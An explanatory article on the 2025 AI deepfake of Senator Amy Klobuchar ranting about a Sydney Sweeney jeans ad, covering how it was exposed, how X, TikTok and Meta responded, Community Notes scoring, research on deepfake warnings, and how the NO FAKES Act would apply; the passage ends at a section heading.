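# The Deepfake Video of Senator Amy Klobuchar on Sydney Sweeney's Jeans Ad, and Her New York Times Op-Ed

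## The video: where it came from and how it was shown to be fake

At the end of July 2025, a video spread on social media that seemed to show Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic US senator from Minnesota, using her time at a Senate hearing to give a crude speech about a jeans advertisement with the actress Sydney Sweeney. She never gave that speech, and the video was a deepfake, a realistic video, image or audio recording made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Klobuchar responded on 20 August in the New York Times with *What I didn’t say about Sydney Sweeney* (2025), an opinion article in which she asked Congress to create a right to have such videos removed.

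Klobuchar has sat in the Senate since 2007 and won the election for governor of Minnesota in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Amy Klobuchar wins election for governor in Minnesota* (2026). She had worked on technology law for years before the video appeared. She and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had promoted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law on intimate images shared without consent, which President Donald Trump signed earlier in 2025. She also cosponsored the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give each person a right over digital copies of their voice and likeness. It is unknown whether the video's maker knew or cared about this work.

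### The advertisement

American Eagle, a US clothing chain that sells mainly to teenagers, launched its fall denim campaign on 23 July 2025 with the line "Sydney Sweeney has great jeans". The line is a pun on "genes", which some of the videos spelled out. In the video that drew the most anger, Sweeney said that genes pass from parents to children and often determine traits such as hair and eye color, then added, "My jeans are blue." Because Sweeney is white, blonde and blue-eyed, some critics heard a deliberate or careless allusion to eugenics, the discredited theory that selective breeding could improve humanity. Others thought the critics were reading far too much into a joke. American Eagle had wanted some kind of reaction. *Social media meltdown over Sydney Sweeney’s jeans ad* (D'Innocenzio, 2025) reported that the company's marketing chief had told the trade press the campaign was "definitely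 going to push buttons".

The argument over the ad soon became partisan. Tuquero (2025), in *On X, support for American Eagle ads with Sydney Sweeney’s ‘good jeans’*, collected posts on X (formerly Twitter) from 23 to 31 July that gave an opinion on the ads and had more than 1,000 views. Fifty-eight defended the campaign or attacked its critics, with 87.1 million views in total, while four criticized it, with 11 million. Vice President JD Vance said on a podcast that the Democrats' strategy seemed to be to call anyone who finds Sweeney attractive a Nazi. Yet Tuquero, who writes for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found no examples of Democratic leaders commenting on the ad. The fake clip appeared to provide one by showing a Democratic senator ranting about it.

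### The hearing

The footage came from a 30 July hearing on a national data privacy law, held by the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy and technology. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, chaired the hearing, and Klobuchar was the senior Democrat. Five witnesses testified. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protecting the Virtual You* (2026), covers the whole session, from 2:47 to 4:22 p.m.

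Klobuchar's opening statement covered Google's and Meta's advertising revenues, data breaches, and companies that use personal data to charge each customer a different price. She also spoke of the murder of her friend Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House, whose killer had her address. The closest she came to the subject of the fake was a passage about Facebook. A whistleblower had testified that the company could tell when teenage girls felt vulnerable, and Klobuchar gave the example of a girl who deletes a selfie and then sees an ad for diet products. Blackburn brought up the NO FAKES Act in one of her questions, calling protection of a person's voice and likeness a form of privacy.

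### What the fake showed, and how such fakes are made

In the fake video, Klobuchar sits in her place at the hearing and demands "representation" in advertising. She says that if Republicans have beautiful women in their ads, Democrats want ads too, and she describes in obscene terms the loud, overweight women who should appear in them. She calls the Democrats "the party of ugly people", most of them "too fat to wear jeans or too ugly to go outside". The speech is just over a hundred words long in the transcript from *Video Of Amy Klobuchar Saying 'Perfect Titties' About The Sydney Sweeney Ad* (Tereszcuk, 2025), a Lead Stories fact check.

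Much of the video besides those words is real. In an interview in Audacy's *Sen. Amy Klobuchar, one of Washington's harshest AI critics*, Klobuchar told the Minnesota radio station WCCO that one of her actual staff members was standing behind her in the picture and that her mouth seemed to move to the words. Those details suggest a common type of deepfake, in which someone replaces the speech in a genuine recording and leaves the rest of the scene alone.

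Making such a video usually takes two programs, a voice cloner and a lip-sync program. The voice cloner reduces a sample of the target's speech to a set of numbers that capture the voice's timbre, pitch and accent, and a speech generator then reads out any typed script with those qualities. Klobuchar said in remarks carried by Capitol Releases that a few seconds of audio are enough, and the hearing provided many minutes of her talking into a microphone. For each frame of the original video, the lip-sync program works out which mouth shape fits the new soundtrack, redraws the lower part of the face to match, and blends the patch into the image. The eyes, the hands, the room and the people in the background stay as the camera recorded them, which is a large part of why the result is convincing.

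The programs used to make this clip are unknown, and neither Klobuchar nor Tereszcuk names any. The hearing footage was well suited to a deepfake. Veltman (2026) reported in *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* that fakes of late-night television hosts are easier to make than other deepfakes, and a senator at a hearing is similarly a seated person who talks at length in a fixed setting. Deepfakes had also appeared soon after real footage before. In October 2023, according to Snopes, an X account posted a doctored interview with Senator Lindsey Graham within hours of CBS broadcasting the real one.

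### Two days in July

The Klobuchar video appeared about as quickly. Tereszcuk dates a copy on YouTube to 30 July, the day of the hearing. If that date is right and follows Washington time, the maker had a little over nine hours between the opening of the hearing and midnight. Klobuchar posted her own clip of the hearing on YouTube the same day, and Tereszcuk identifies it as the source of the fake. But the check includes no frame-by-frame match, so the maker could have used another recording of the hearing.

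The video was on X by 31 July, although most people who know of it first heard about it in August. The press coverage listed in *Senator Amy Klobuchar Targeted by Viral AI Deepfake Video* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, begins on 20 August, the day of the op-ed. By then the clip had circulated for three weeks with little or no national reporting to contradict it.

The video circulated with at least two captions, which partly shaped how viewers took it in those weeks. The caption on the YouTube copy began with "BREAKING!!!" and said the senator "weights in" [sic] on the new ad. The same caption appeared on X on 31 July, in a post that survives in a mirrored copy of Gizmodo's article *Amy Klobuchar Promotes Law Against Deepfakes*. Another X post from that day, which Tereszcuk examined, was captioned "OK, WHO DID THIS?"

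The "BREAKING!!!" caption imitates a news alert and gives no hint that the clip is a joke. "OK, WHO DID THIS?" implies that somebody made the video, and a viewer who knows the idiom would expect a prank, but someone scrolling past with the sound on could easily miss the hint. Other fakes about the same ad gave clearer signs that they were fake. Miller's *Parodist Produced Viral FAKE Video* examined an AI video of Sweeney insulting her critics, also from 31 July, which ended with a dictionary definition of the word "unreal" and came from an account that regularly discloses its fakes. That video has no known connection to the Klobuchar deepfake.

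The captions are evidence about the people who posted the clip, but weaker evidence about its maker, who may have been someone else and may have had another audience in mind. They also don't show how many viewers believed it. Klobuchar wrote that "some clearly thought it was real" but gave no example. The best evidence that such a clip could fool people is a case described by Techdirt (2025), a technology-policy blog. Someone made an almost identical deepfake of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the same controversy, and the newscaster Chris Cuomo publicly rebuked her as if the words were hers. Whether the Klobuchar video counts as satire is a separate legal dispute.

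### How it was exposed

Klobuchar was the first to expose the fake in the national press. She needed no technical help because she knew what she had said at the hearing. In her op-ed, she wrote that she could tell immediately that someone had used footage from the hearing, but she conceded that the result "looked and sounded very real".

Tereszcuk's fact-check came out after the op-ed and relies partly on Klobuchar's denial in it. It also compares the fake with the video Klobuchar uploaded herself, in which she talks about data privacy and doesn't mention Sweeney or the ad. Tereszcuk does not report examining the sound or image for signs of synthesis.

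Klobuchar's own video and her denial are decent evidence, but both come from her, and a politician who had said something disastrous could leave it out of her video and deny it afterwards. The official transcript, printed in 2026, covers the whole session and does not mention Sweeney, American Eagle or the advertisement. A senator who talked like this in front of a Republican chair and five witnesses would also have made the news that evening, but Tuquero looked for comments by leading Democrats two days later and found none. There is no serious doubt that the speech is fabricated.

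There is less evidence that AI made the video than that the video is fake. The evidence for AI is how the clip looks and sounds, along with Klobuchar's description of it. A skilled impressionist could have supplied the voice, but it is hard to match the lips in real footage to new words convincingly without AI, so AI is by far the most likely explanation. Nobody appears to have published an analysis that would confirm it.

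The maker is unknown too. Klobuchar, Tereszcuk and Gizmodo's reporter do not name the person, and the people who posted the surviving copies may not have made the video. Investigators sometimes learn more, as when DFRLab's disinformation researchers traced a fake of Mark Carney to a particular TikTok account (*Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X*, 2025). That post carried an AI label and named the tool used for the audio. The copies of the Klobuchar clip described so far had no such label.

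### More than a million views

The view count that made the video seem like national news comes from Klobuchar. In the op-ed, she wrote that she noticed the clip "later that week", when it was circulating on X "to the tune of more than a million views". In a WCCO interview at the Minnesota State Fair the day after the op-ed appeared, she said she found it "the next day" and put the total at over 1.5 million. She said she was briefly pleased that a hearing on privacy had done so well online, and then she clicked on the clip.

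Both accounts can be true. The day after a Wednesday hearing is later that week, and the count may have reached 1.5 million after she first saw the clip. If she saw a million views the next day, the clip had reached them in about 24 hours.

Nobody else has confirmed the figure of a million views. Gizmodo's *Amy Klobuchar Promotes Law Against Deepfakes* reports difficulty finding the post with that many views, though many other people were reposting the video by then. Tereszcuk gives no count for the post on X. The original may have disappeared, X's search may have failed to find it, or the figure may combine the views of several posts.

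Still, the number is believable, because a million views was not unusual for a post about this dispute. The 58 posts in Tuquero's sample that took American Eagle's side averaged about 1.5 million views each, although a few very popular ones probably raised that average. X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so a million views means fewer than a million people saw the post, and fewer still watched to the end or believed what they heard. Counts taken after 20 August are of little use for judging the original spread, because the op-ed sent people looking for the clip.

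Klobuchar told WCCO that as soon as she realized what she was watching, she started writing letters and making calls to get the video taken down or labeled.

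## What X, TikTok and Meta did, and what a label can repair

Klobuchar writes in the op-ed that, in response to those letters and calls, TikTok took the video down, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) labeled it as AI, and X refused to do either. X suggested that she try to get a Community Note but would not help her add one. Community Notes are corrections that X users write and rate. A note appears under a post once enough raters with differing views find it helpful.

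This is Klobuchar's account, and none of the three companies appears to have publicly confirmed or disputed it. The Hill asked X for comment for *Klobuchar weighs in on deepfake video of her talking about Sydney Sweeney*, but the article includes no reply. Her account of what TikTok and Meta did fits their written rules, but X's refusal is harder to reconcile with its own.

### TikTok and Meta

TikTok had the strictest rule. Its *Integrity and Authenticity* (2024), in force until 13 September 2025, banned misleading AI-made or edited media that falsely showed a public figure being degraded, or taking a position on a political issue or a commercial product. The fake speech fits nearly every part of that description. The ban applied to labeled content too, so a label would not have kept the clip up, but its humor might have. The same rules allowed "a spoof about a politician", and TikTok's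 *Enforcement* (2024) listed satire among the reasons for leaving up a post that would otherwise break them. TikTok's moderators either rejected that reading of the clip or never considered it.

TikTok replaced the list of banned depictions with broader wording in its September 2025 update, Social Media Today reported. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks platforms' terms, captured the clause in July 2026. It bans AI content that "misleads about matters of public importance or that harms individuals". The Klobuchar video would probably still break the rule, though moderators now have more discretion.

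Meta removes much less. Under its *Misinformation* standard, it removes mainly falsehoods that are likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with voting. It may label other realistic fakes that create a "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" about something important. The standard's last dated change was in April 2025, so the rule that applied to the Klobuchar video was still in place a year later.

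Labeling a video this way is harder than the rule suggests. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a March 2026 decision by the body that reviews Meta's moderation, describes three labels. Meta's systems can add the basic one, "AI Info", to still images automatically, but a video gets it only if the uploader discloses using AI or the case reaches Meta's policy staff. Only those staff can apply the other two, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI". Klobuchar doesn't say which label her video got. Since a senator was complaining about it, it seems more likely that Meta's staff decided to label it than that the uploader disclosed using AI.

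People without a Senate office have a harder time getting platforms to act. The Oversight Board's case concerned a fake video of ruined buildings in Haifa, Israel, which got more than 700,000 views in June 2025. Six users reported it nine times, but nobody at Meta reviewed it until the Board took the case. Meta then decided that it was too late for a label to matter. The Board told Meta to apply the "High Risk" labels far more often and to write a separate standard for AI content. Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, reports that Meta declined to write the standard in May 2026 and was still assessing the request to apply the labels more often. In April 2026, the Board selected a case closer to Klobuchar's, about an eight-second clip, apparently AI-made, of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar raging about automated campaign calls. According to Meta's *AI-Generated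 Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026), the company had found no violation and left the clip up.

Meta's labels also don't automatically reduce a video's reach, although someone who tries to reshare the post may get a pop-up warning. Users rarely interact with the labels. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that "AI Info" labels appeared on Facebook users' screens more than 380 billion times over 29 days in October 2024, and that users clicked or otherwise acted on them about 26 million times, or roughly once in 15,000 appearances.

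### Did X's own rule cover the video?

Klobuchar quotes X's rule accurately but leaves out a condition. Under X's *Authenticity* (2025), dated April 2025, a video breaks the rule if someone has significantly and deceptively altered or fabricated it, the user shared it "as authentic", and it could cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or do serious harm.

The video counts as altered under the policy, which gives "overdubbed audio" and AI fabrications of real people as examples. Whether a user shared it as authentic depends on the caption. The "BREAKING!!!" copies presented it as authentic, but a user who wrote "OK, WHO DID THIS?" could invoke the policy's exception for sharing manipulated media "in non-deceptive ways".

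The confusion test gives X the most discretion. What a senator said at a Senate hearing is a public issue, even if a jeans ad hardly is, and a million views is a wide enough audience. X could argue that few of those viewers were fooled, but the rule fits the "BREAKING!!!" copies well enough that X could have acted on them.

The 2025 policy has no exception for satirical media. X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) exempted memes and satire that did not cause significant confusion about whether the media were real. The 2025 text mentions parody only in its rules on accounts that imitate somebody, so a satirist must rely on the exception for non-deceptive sharing, which probably protects much the same jokes. The 2025 text, still in place in June 2026, also drops labels from the list of penalties. It lists reduced reach, deletion and suspension only as "potential" options, so X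 had not promised to take any action.

X had a better reason for refusing to help with a Community Note. Its staff cannot edit notes, according to its help page, and writing them for senators would defeat much of the purpose of a system that depends on independent users. But according to the same page, X can still label or remove a post that breaks its rules, whether or not the post has a note. Referring Klobuchar to Community Notes therefore did not answer her complaint about the rule.

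### How a Community Note gets onto a post

Contributors to X's Community Notes need an account at least six months old and a verified phone number (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*). They start by rating other people's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful before they earn the right to write their own. A new note stays hidden from ordinary users until it has at least five ratings and a high enough score. Its status can change for two weeks, after which X locks it.

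The score does not come from a simple count of votes. An early version of the program, then called Birdwatch, required 84% of a note's ratings to be favorable, which left it open to groups voting together. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced that rule with a model that tries to predict every rating:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $\hat{r}_{un}$ is the rating the model predicts rater $u$ will give note $n$. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives the coding as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The term $\mu$ is raters' general tendency to approve of notes, and $i_u$ is how lenient rater $u$ is. The product $f_u \cdot f_n$ represents shared viewpoint. It is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of a scale and negative when they are on opposite sides. The model infers the scale from who has agreed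 with whom in the past, without X asking anyone's politics. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X limits the scale to one dimension.

The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness, the approval that leniency and shared viewpoint can't explain. In the core model, X shows a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and classifies it as not helpful if $i_n$ is −0.08 or below, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Notes in between need more ratings.

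Suppose someone had written a note under the Klobuchar video pointing out that the speech was fake, and six people had rated it. Three are at +1 on the viewpoint scale and three at −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $\mu$ be 0.3, let all six be equally lenient ($i_u = 0$), and choose the note's two values to fit each side's average rating.

| Ratings from the +1 side | Ratings from the −1 side | Note's viewpoint, $f_n$ | Note's helpfulness, $i_n$ | Result |
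|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Hidden |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.37 | Hidden |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.17 | 0.53 | Shown |

In the first row, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1 for one side and 0.3 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0 for the other, so the viewpoint term accounts for the whole disagreement. In the second row, the note stays hidden even though two-thirds of the raters find it helpful. It appears only when a second person from the −1 side finds it helpful.

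Recruiting more supporters from one side does not solve the problem. If only +1 raters had voted and all of them had approved, the ratings would fit a good note and a partisan one equally well. A penalty on large values, five times as heavy for helpfulness as for viewpoint, determines how the model divides the score between the two. Here the note would get about 0.12 for helpfulness and 0.58 for viewpoint, and it would stay hidden despite unanimous approval. The table omits this penalty, which would lower the scores there too, most of all for notes with few ratings.

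A note on this video would have needed approval from some people who enjoyed seeing a Democrat look ridiculous. They might have given it, since many people will admit that a funny clip is fake. But raters can also reject a note because they think the post doesn't need one, and anyone who took the clip for an obvious joke had reason to do that.

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues examined about 1.8 million Community Notes written up to July 2025 and found that only 11.5% reached the agreement needed for publication. The published notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. Very late notes may raise that average. But if the video already had a million views when Klobuchar found it "the next day", as one of her two accounts implies, a note published at the average time would have missed much of the audience.

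*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10% of them, and nearly a third of those displayed later disappeared as more ratings came in. The share of notes that succeed has also broadly fallen since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

The press coverage does not mention any note on the Klobuchar video. X publishes its notes data, so anyone with the address of the original post could check whether it ever received one, but no one appears to have published the result of such a check.

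### The Carney video

X had labeled a political deepfake less than three months earlier. DFRLab found 18 posts on X that shared a deepfake of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, seeming to announce that the government would phase out older cars. X put a "manipulated media" label on one post from 4 May 2025 with about 2.4 million views, but not on another from the same day with about 1.5 million, although both showed the same fake. Community Notes were more consistent, and users frequently attached them with a link to the real speech.

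X therefore had a working label when Klobuchar complained, but either decided not to use it or never made a decision. In November 2025, MEXC's *X introduces new 'manipulated media' label to flag doctored images and videos* (2025) described the label as new, but the Carney post shows that some version of it already existed. X may have seen a stronger case for labeling the Carney video because it imitated an official announcement of a policy that would affect millions of drivers. That could explain why X treated Klobuchar's video differently, but not why it treated two copies of the Carney video differently.

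The Carney case also shows the limits of labels and removal. The original TikTok post had an AI label, but it still drew more than two million views and comments from people who believed it. After TikTok removed that post, DFRLab found four others with versions of the video still up. One TikTok user then repeated the false claims to the camera without showing the fake, and that video got almost four million views. TikTok's removal of the Klobuchar clip may likewise have covered only some copies.

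### Does it help to know that a video is fake?

Klobuchar gives another reason for wanting more than a label. She writes that studies, which she does not name, have shown that people who see such content "develop lasting negative views" of the person in it, even when they know it is fake. Later experiments support her claim that people develop negative views, but not her claim that those views last.

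*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which people watched a deepfake confession by a fictional person and then rated that person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The second experiment, with 275 Americans, shows the effect of a warning most clearly. Its video seemed to show a local official admitting to a bribe. Viewers who got no warning gave an average rating of 2.14. Those who first read that this particular video was a deepfake averaged 0.62, and a control group, for whom noise covered the incriminating words, averaged −0.29. The warning removed a little over 60% of the video's effect on guilt ratings.

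The remaining influence was still considerable, at 0.60 standard deviations above the control group. In the first experiment, with 175 people, the same gap was 0.96 standard deviations. The third experiment used a different story, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, and its 223 British participants also leaned toward believing the confession after a warning. The influence persisted even among people who said they believed the warning.

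Part of this may have a less worrying explanation. The characters were invented, so participants had little to go on besides the video and may have treated it as part of the story they were judging. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. They also asked about guilt immediately after the video, so their results don't show whether participants' opinions lasted.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with the same limits. Its 1,250 British participants watched a deepfake witness accuse a fictional politician of a hit-and-run, except for a control group that saw no video. Among those who watched, the warning accounted for about 13% of the variation in guilt scores (partial eta squared of 0.126), a substantial effect. Warned viewers still thought the politician guiltier than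 the control group did.

*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes the closest match to Klobuchar's claim, a study of real politicians by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues. In 2021 they surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week. Some of the Americans watched a fake in which Representative Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathize with the Capitol rioters, and some of the Dutch watched one of the politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigrants. Viewers found the fakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinion of the politicians still fell, most of all among the politicians' own supporters. A fact-check shown immediately afterwards made people doubt the video more but did not repair the politician's reputation. Petrova gives no effect sizes.

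By the end of the week, however, the damage had largely faded. This is the best available evidence on whether such damage is "lasting", and it goes against Klobuchar. But the people surveyed saw a fake only once or twice, while her video circulated for weeks. The Americans who saw the Pelosi fake twice thought worse of Pelosi than those who saw it once, so repeated viewing could keep renewing an effect that would otherwise fade. A label leaves the video up for people to see again, while removal at least reduces the number of copies. Under the NO FAKES Act, a label would not be a defense.

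## What the op-ed asked for, and how the NO FAKES Act would treat this video

In the op-ed, Klobuchar describes failing to get the video off X, even though she had a Senate staff and years of experience in technology law and spent "hours of time and resources" on it. She takes this as a sign of how powerless people are against deepfakes. She asks why tech companies' profits should come before people's rights to their own images and voices, and why the people who make and spread such fakes face no consequences.

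Klobuchar admits that the video of her is far from the worst example and describes two more serious ones. In July 2025, news broke that an impostor had used AI to pose as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and had approached a governor, a member of Congress and three or more foreign ministers. The year before, someone in Maryland had cloned a high school principal's voice to fake a recording of him making racist and antisemitic remarks. The school system put him on leave before anyone proved that the recording was fake.

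Both cases show serious harm, but the bill she recommends would have done little about either. The Rubio impostor contacted a handful of officials directly, while the bill deals with fakes distributed to the public. A right to removal could help a principal whose cloned voice spreads on social media, but it would not stop an employer from acting on the recording first. The Maryland case is also a poor example of fakes without consequences, because authorities arrested and charged the school's athletic director, as Senator Marsha Blackburn's office notes in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026).

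### Removal and labels

Klobuchar wants people to have a right to make social media companies remove deepfakes of them, with exceptions for speech that the First Amendment protects. She says the NO FAKES Act would provide this right. She also wants a law requiring labels on content that is "substantially generated by A.I."

The NO FAKES Act contains no labeling requirement, so Congress would have to pass another law to meet the second demand. Klobuchar's wording might also not cover the deepfake of her, in which AI probably changed only the voice and the mouth. A law could count those changes as substantial because the words are the point of the clip, but it would have to define the term that way. A label that depends on the uploader's honesty would also do little to stop someone who wants to deceive people.

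She points to a foreign model for each demand. For labels, she cites the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. As adopted, the act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it. Both duties start in August 2026. The disclosure duty exempts personal, non-professional use, so an anonymous person who makes a deepfake as a joke might not have to label it. For removal, she cites a Danish bill, under consideration in August 2025, that would give citizens copyright over their faces and voices. Under the bill, platforms would have to take down unauthorized deepfakes much as they take down pirated music. The NO FAKES Act is much closer to the Danish proposal than to the European law.

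### Why the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not reach the video

Klobuchar had already helped pass one law on deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which she calls "only the first step". The act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires social media companies to have a procedure for removing them (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*). When Senator Cruz argued for the bill on the Senate floor, he described a high school student who used AI to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude and sent it around the school (the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests*, 2024).

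Whether that law applies depends on what an image shows, so the fake Klobuchar's words, however false or degrading, don't make the video an intimate image. She talks obscenely about women's bodies, but the picture shows only a senator speaking at a hearing.

### From S. 1367 to S. 4591

The NO FAKES Act would cover a much wider range of fakes. It began as a discussion draft in 2023, and senators have introduced a version every year since, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Klobuchar's op-ed promoted the 2025 version, S. 1367, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (2025). Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced it on 9 April 2025 with Klobuchar, Blackburn and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. Blackburn's subcommittee held a hearing on it the following month, but the bill went no further.

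Coons introduced a revised bill, S. 4591, on 20 May 2026, and House members introduced a companion, H.R. 8915. The Senate bill has 15 cosponsors, eight Republicans and seven Democrats. Both versions would give every person a property right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. People could license the right but could not sell it outright while alive, and heirs could hold it for up to 70 years after the person's death if they continued to use it.

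The biggest change in the 2026 bill is the counter-notification, which lets an uploader formally contest a removal. Under S. 1367, a platform that received a valid complaint had to take the material down to keep its protection from liability, and the uploader had no formal way to get it restored. The person complaining had to state only a good-faith belief that the material was an unauthorized replica. The 2026 bill also requires a statement that no exception, such as the one for satire, applies.

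Other changes protect nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions, and ordinary users who remove a fake once they learn what it is. The bill would override future state laws on replicas in expressive works, although states could still regulate election-related and sexually explicit replicas. State laws that existed on 2 January 2025, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, would remain in force, as Donaldson (2026) explains in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*.

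The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026 by voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted. The bill's sponsors call the approval unanimous, but four senators voiced reservations, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The committee also adopted an amendment that limits liability when a replica resembles an obscure person purely by coincidence. The amended text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), went to the full Senate on 24 June. The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill by 22 June. On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass the Senate bill without a formal vote, as Raw Story reported in *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

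The bill's backers include the record companies, the Motion Picture Association, Disney, the AFL-CIO and the American Bar Association. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' and broadcasters' union, collected more than 16,000 signatures for it. Technology companies including OpenAI, IBM, YouTube and TikTok also endorse it, while the industry group NetChoice opposes it. The list of endorsements from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office includes TikTok but not Meta or X. Of those three platforms, only TikTok removed the video of Klobuchar.

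The bill's limits on toolmakers' liability may help explain OpenAI's support. A toolmaker would be liable only if its product is mainly designed or marketed for making unauthorized replicas of particular people, or has little other commercial use. The company behind a general-purpose voice cloner would not be liable to Klobuchar, even if someone had used its program to make the clip.

### Is the video a digital replica?

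The bill covers only conduct after its enactment, so it would not apply to anything people did with the video in 2025. But suppose it were already in force and someone posted the same clip on X.

For the NO FAKES Act to apply, the video would first have to be a digital replica. The U.S. Senate's reported text defines this as a newly created, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or likeness. The definition covers works in which the person never appeared, as well as altered versions of real appearances if the "fundamental character of the performance or appearance has been materially altered".

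Klobuchar appeared at the hearing, so the rule on altered appearances fits best. Turning her remarks on data privacy into an obscene rant about jeans clearly changed the character of her performance. The video is probably realistic enough to qualify. A court could hear expert evidence on whether a computer generated it, and the altered mouth alone would probably be enough to meet that requirement.

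A misleading cut of the real hearing would probably fall outside the definition, since it would contain no newly created likeness. So would a video in which someone just repeats the fake's claims, as one TikTok user did with the Carney deepfake.

The bill penalizes people for making a replica available to the public, not for merely creating one. They are liable only if they know, or deliberately avoid knowing, that it is an unauthorized replica. Someone who shared the Klobuchar clip believing it was real would owe nothing, as long as they took it down once they learned it was fake. Someone who captioned it "OK, WHO DID THIS?" would have a harder time denying that they knew, although the caption would also help them argue that they were sharing a joke.

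### Notice and removal

A platform's liability starts later than the poster's. X would not be liable for any views the video got before X received a valid notice or a court order, unless it had deliberately avoided receiving one.

Klobuchar or someone acting for her would send the notice to an agent X had registered with the Copyright Office. The notice would need a physical or electronic signature, her contact details, and enough information to find the post. It would also have to state her good-faith belief that the video was an unauthorized replica and that no exception applied. She would have to consider whether the exception for satire applied, because the bill treats a failure to consider the exceptions in good faith as a knowing misrepresentation. The penalty is $25,000 per notice or the injured party's actual damages and legal costs, whichever is greater.

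To keep its safe harbor (protection from liability), X would then have to remove the video "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". The bill sets no deadline in hours, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act allows 48. A large company with moderators on duty would have trouble justifying a delay of several days, but whether a one-day delay would comply is open to argument.

Section 230 of the Communications Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. The bill classifies the new right as intellectual property, so Klobuchar could sue X if it ignored her notice. That would give her much more leverage than letters and phone calls.

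X would also have to use digital fingerprints, which are identifiers computed from files, to find and remove any matching video uploaded after it had processed the notice. Copies already on the site would need notices of their own, so this clip would have required more than one.

If the platform fingerprints the video with a cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different fingerprint, so matching would miss a cropped or recompressed copy. Other techniques can recognize altered copies, and the bill lets the platform choose among them, provided that a false match is practically impossible.

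The committee's amendment changed "unauthorized digital replica" to "unauthorized use of a digital replica" in much of the bill. The new wording fits the idea that the same clip can be unlawful in a hoax and lawful in a news report. Fingerprint-matching software would match the file in both cases, but it can't determine why someone posted it.

### Getting the video back up

An uploader who thought the removal was a mistake could send X a counter-notification. It would need the uploader's address, telephone number and email address, and a handwritten signature witnessed in person by a notary. The uploader would have to declare under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and state that the clip was not a replica, that Klobuchar had authorized it, or that an exception or other defense covered it. Only the last of these is plausible here, and an uploader who chose it would have to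 explain briefly why the exception or defense applied. The uploader would also have to accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.

If X wanted to restore the video, it would have to send Klobuchar a copy of the counter-notification, so an anonymous satirist would have to reveal their identity to the senator they had mocked. A false counter-notification carries the same $25,000 penalty as a false notice.

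Klobuchar might learn the uploader's name even without a counter-notification. She could ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena ordering X to disclose whatever it knew about the person's identity. She would need only a copy of her notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn statement of her purpose. If the papers were in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena, without a judge first having to decide whether the video was satire. This may be one of the most useful parts of the bill for someone who complains that the makers of deepfakes face no consequences.

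After receiving the counter-notification, X would have to wait at least 14 days before restoring the video. If Klobuchar sued during that time, the clip would have to stay down. If nobody sued, X could still choose not to restore it, because the bill only sets out what a platform must do if it "opts to replace the removed material". Donaldson writes that the platform restores the content in that case, but the bill doesn't require this.

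The delay looks long when applied to the dates of the real case. If Klobuchar had sent a notice on 31 July, X had removed the video that day, and the uploader had found a notary on 1 August, the clip could have returned on 15 August at the earliest, when a joke about late July's news would have been stale.

### What the video would cost

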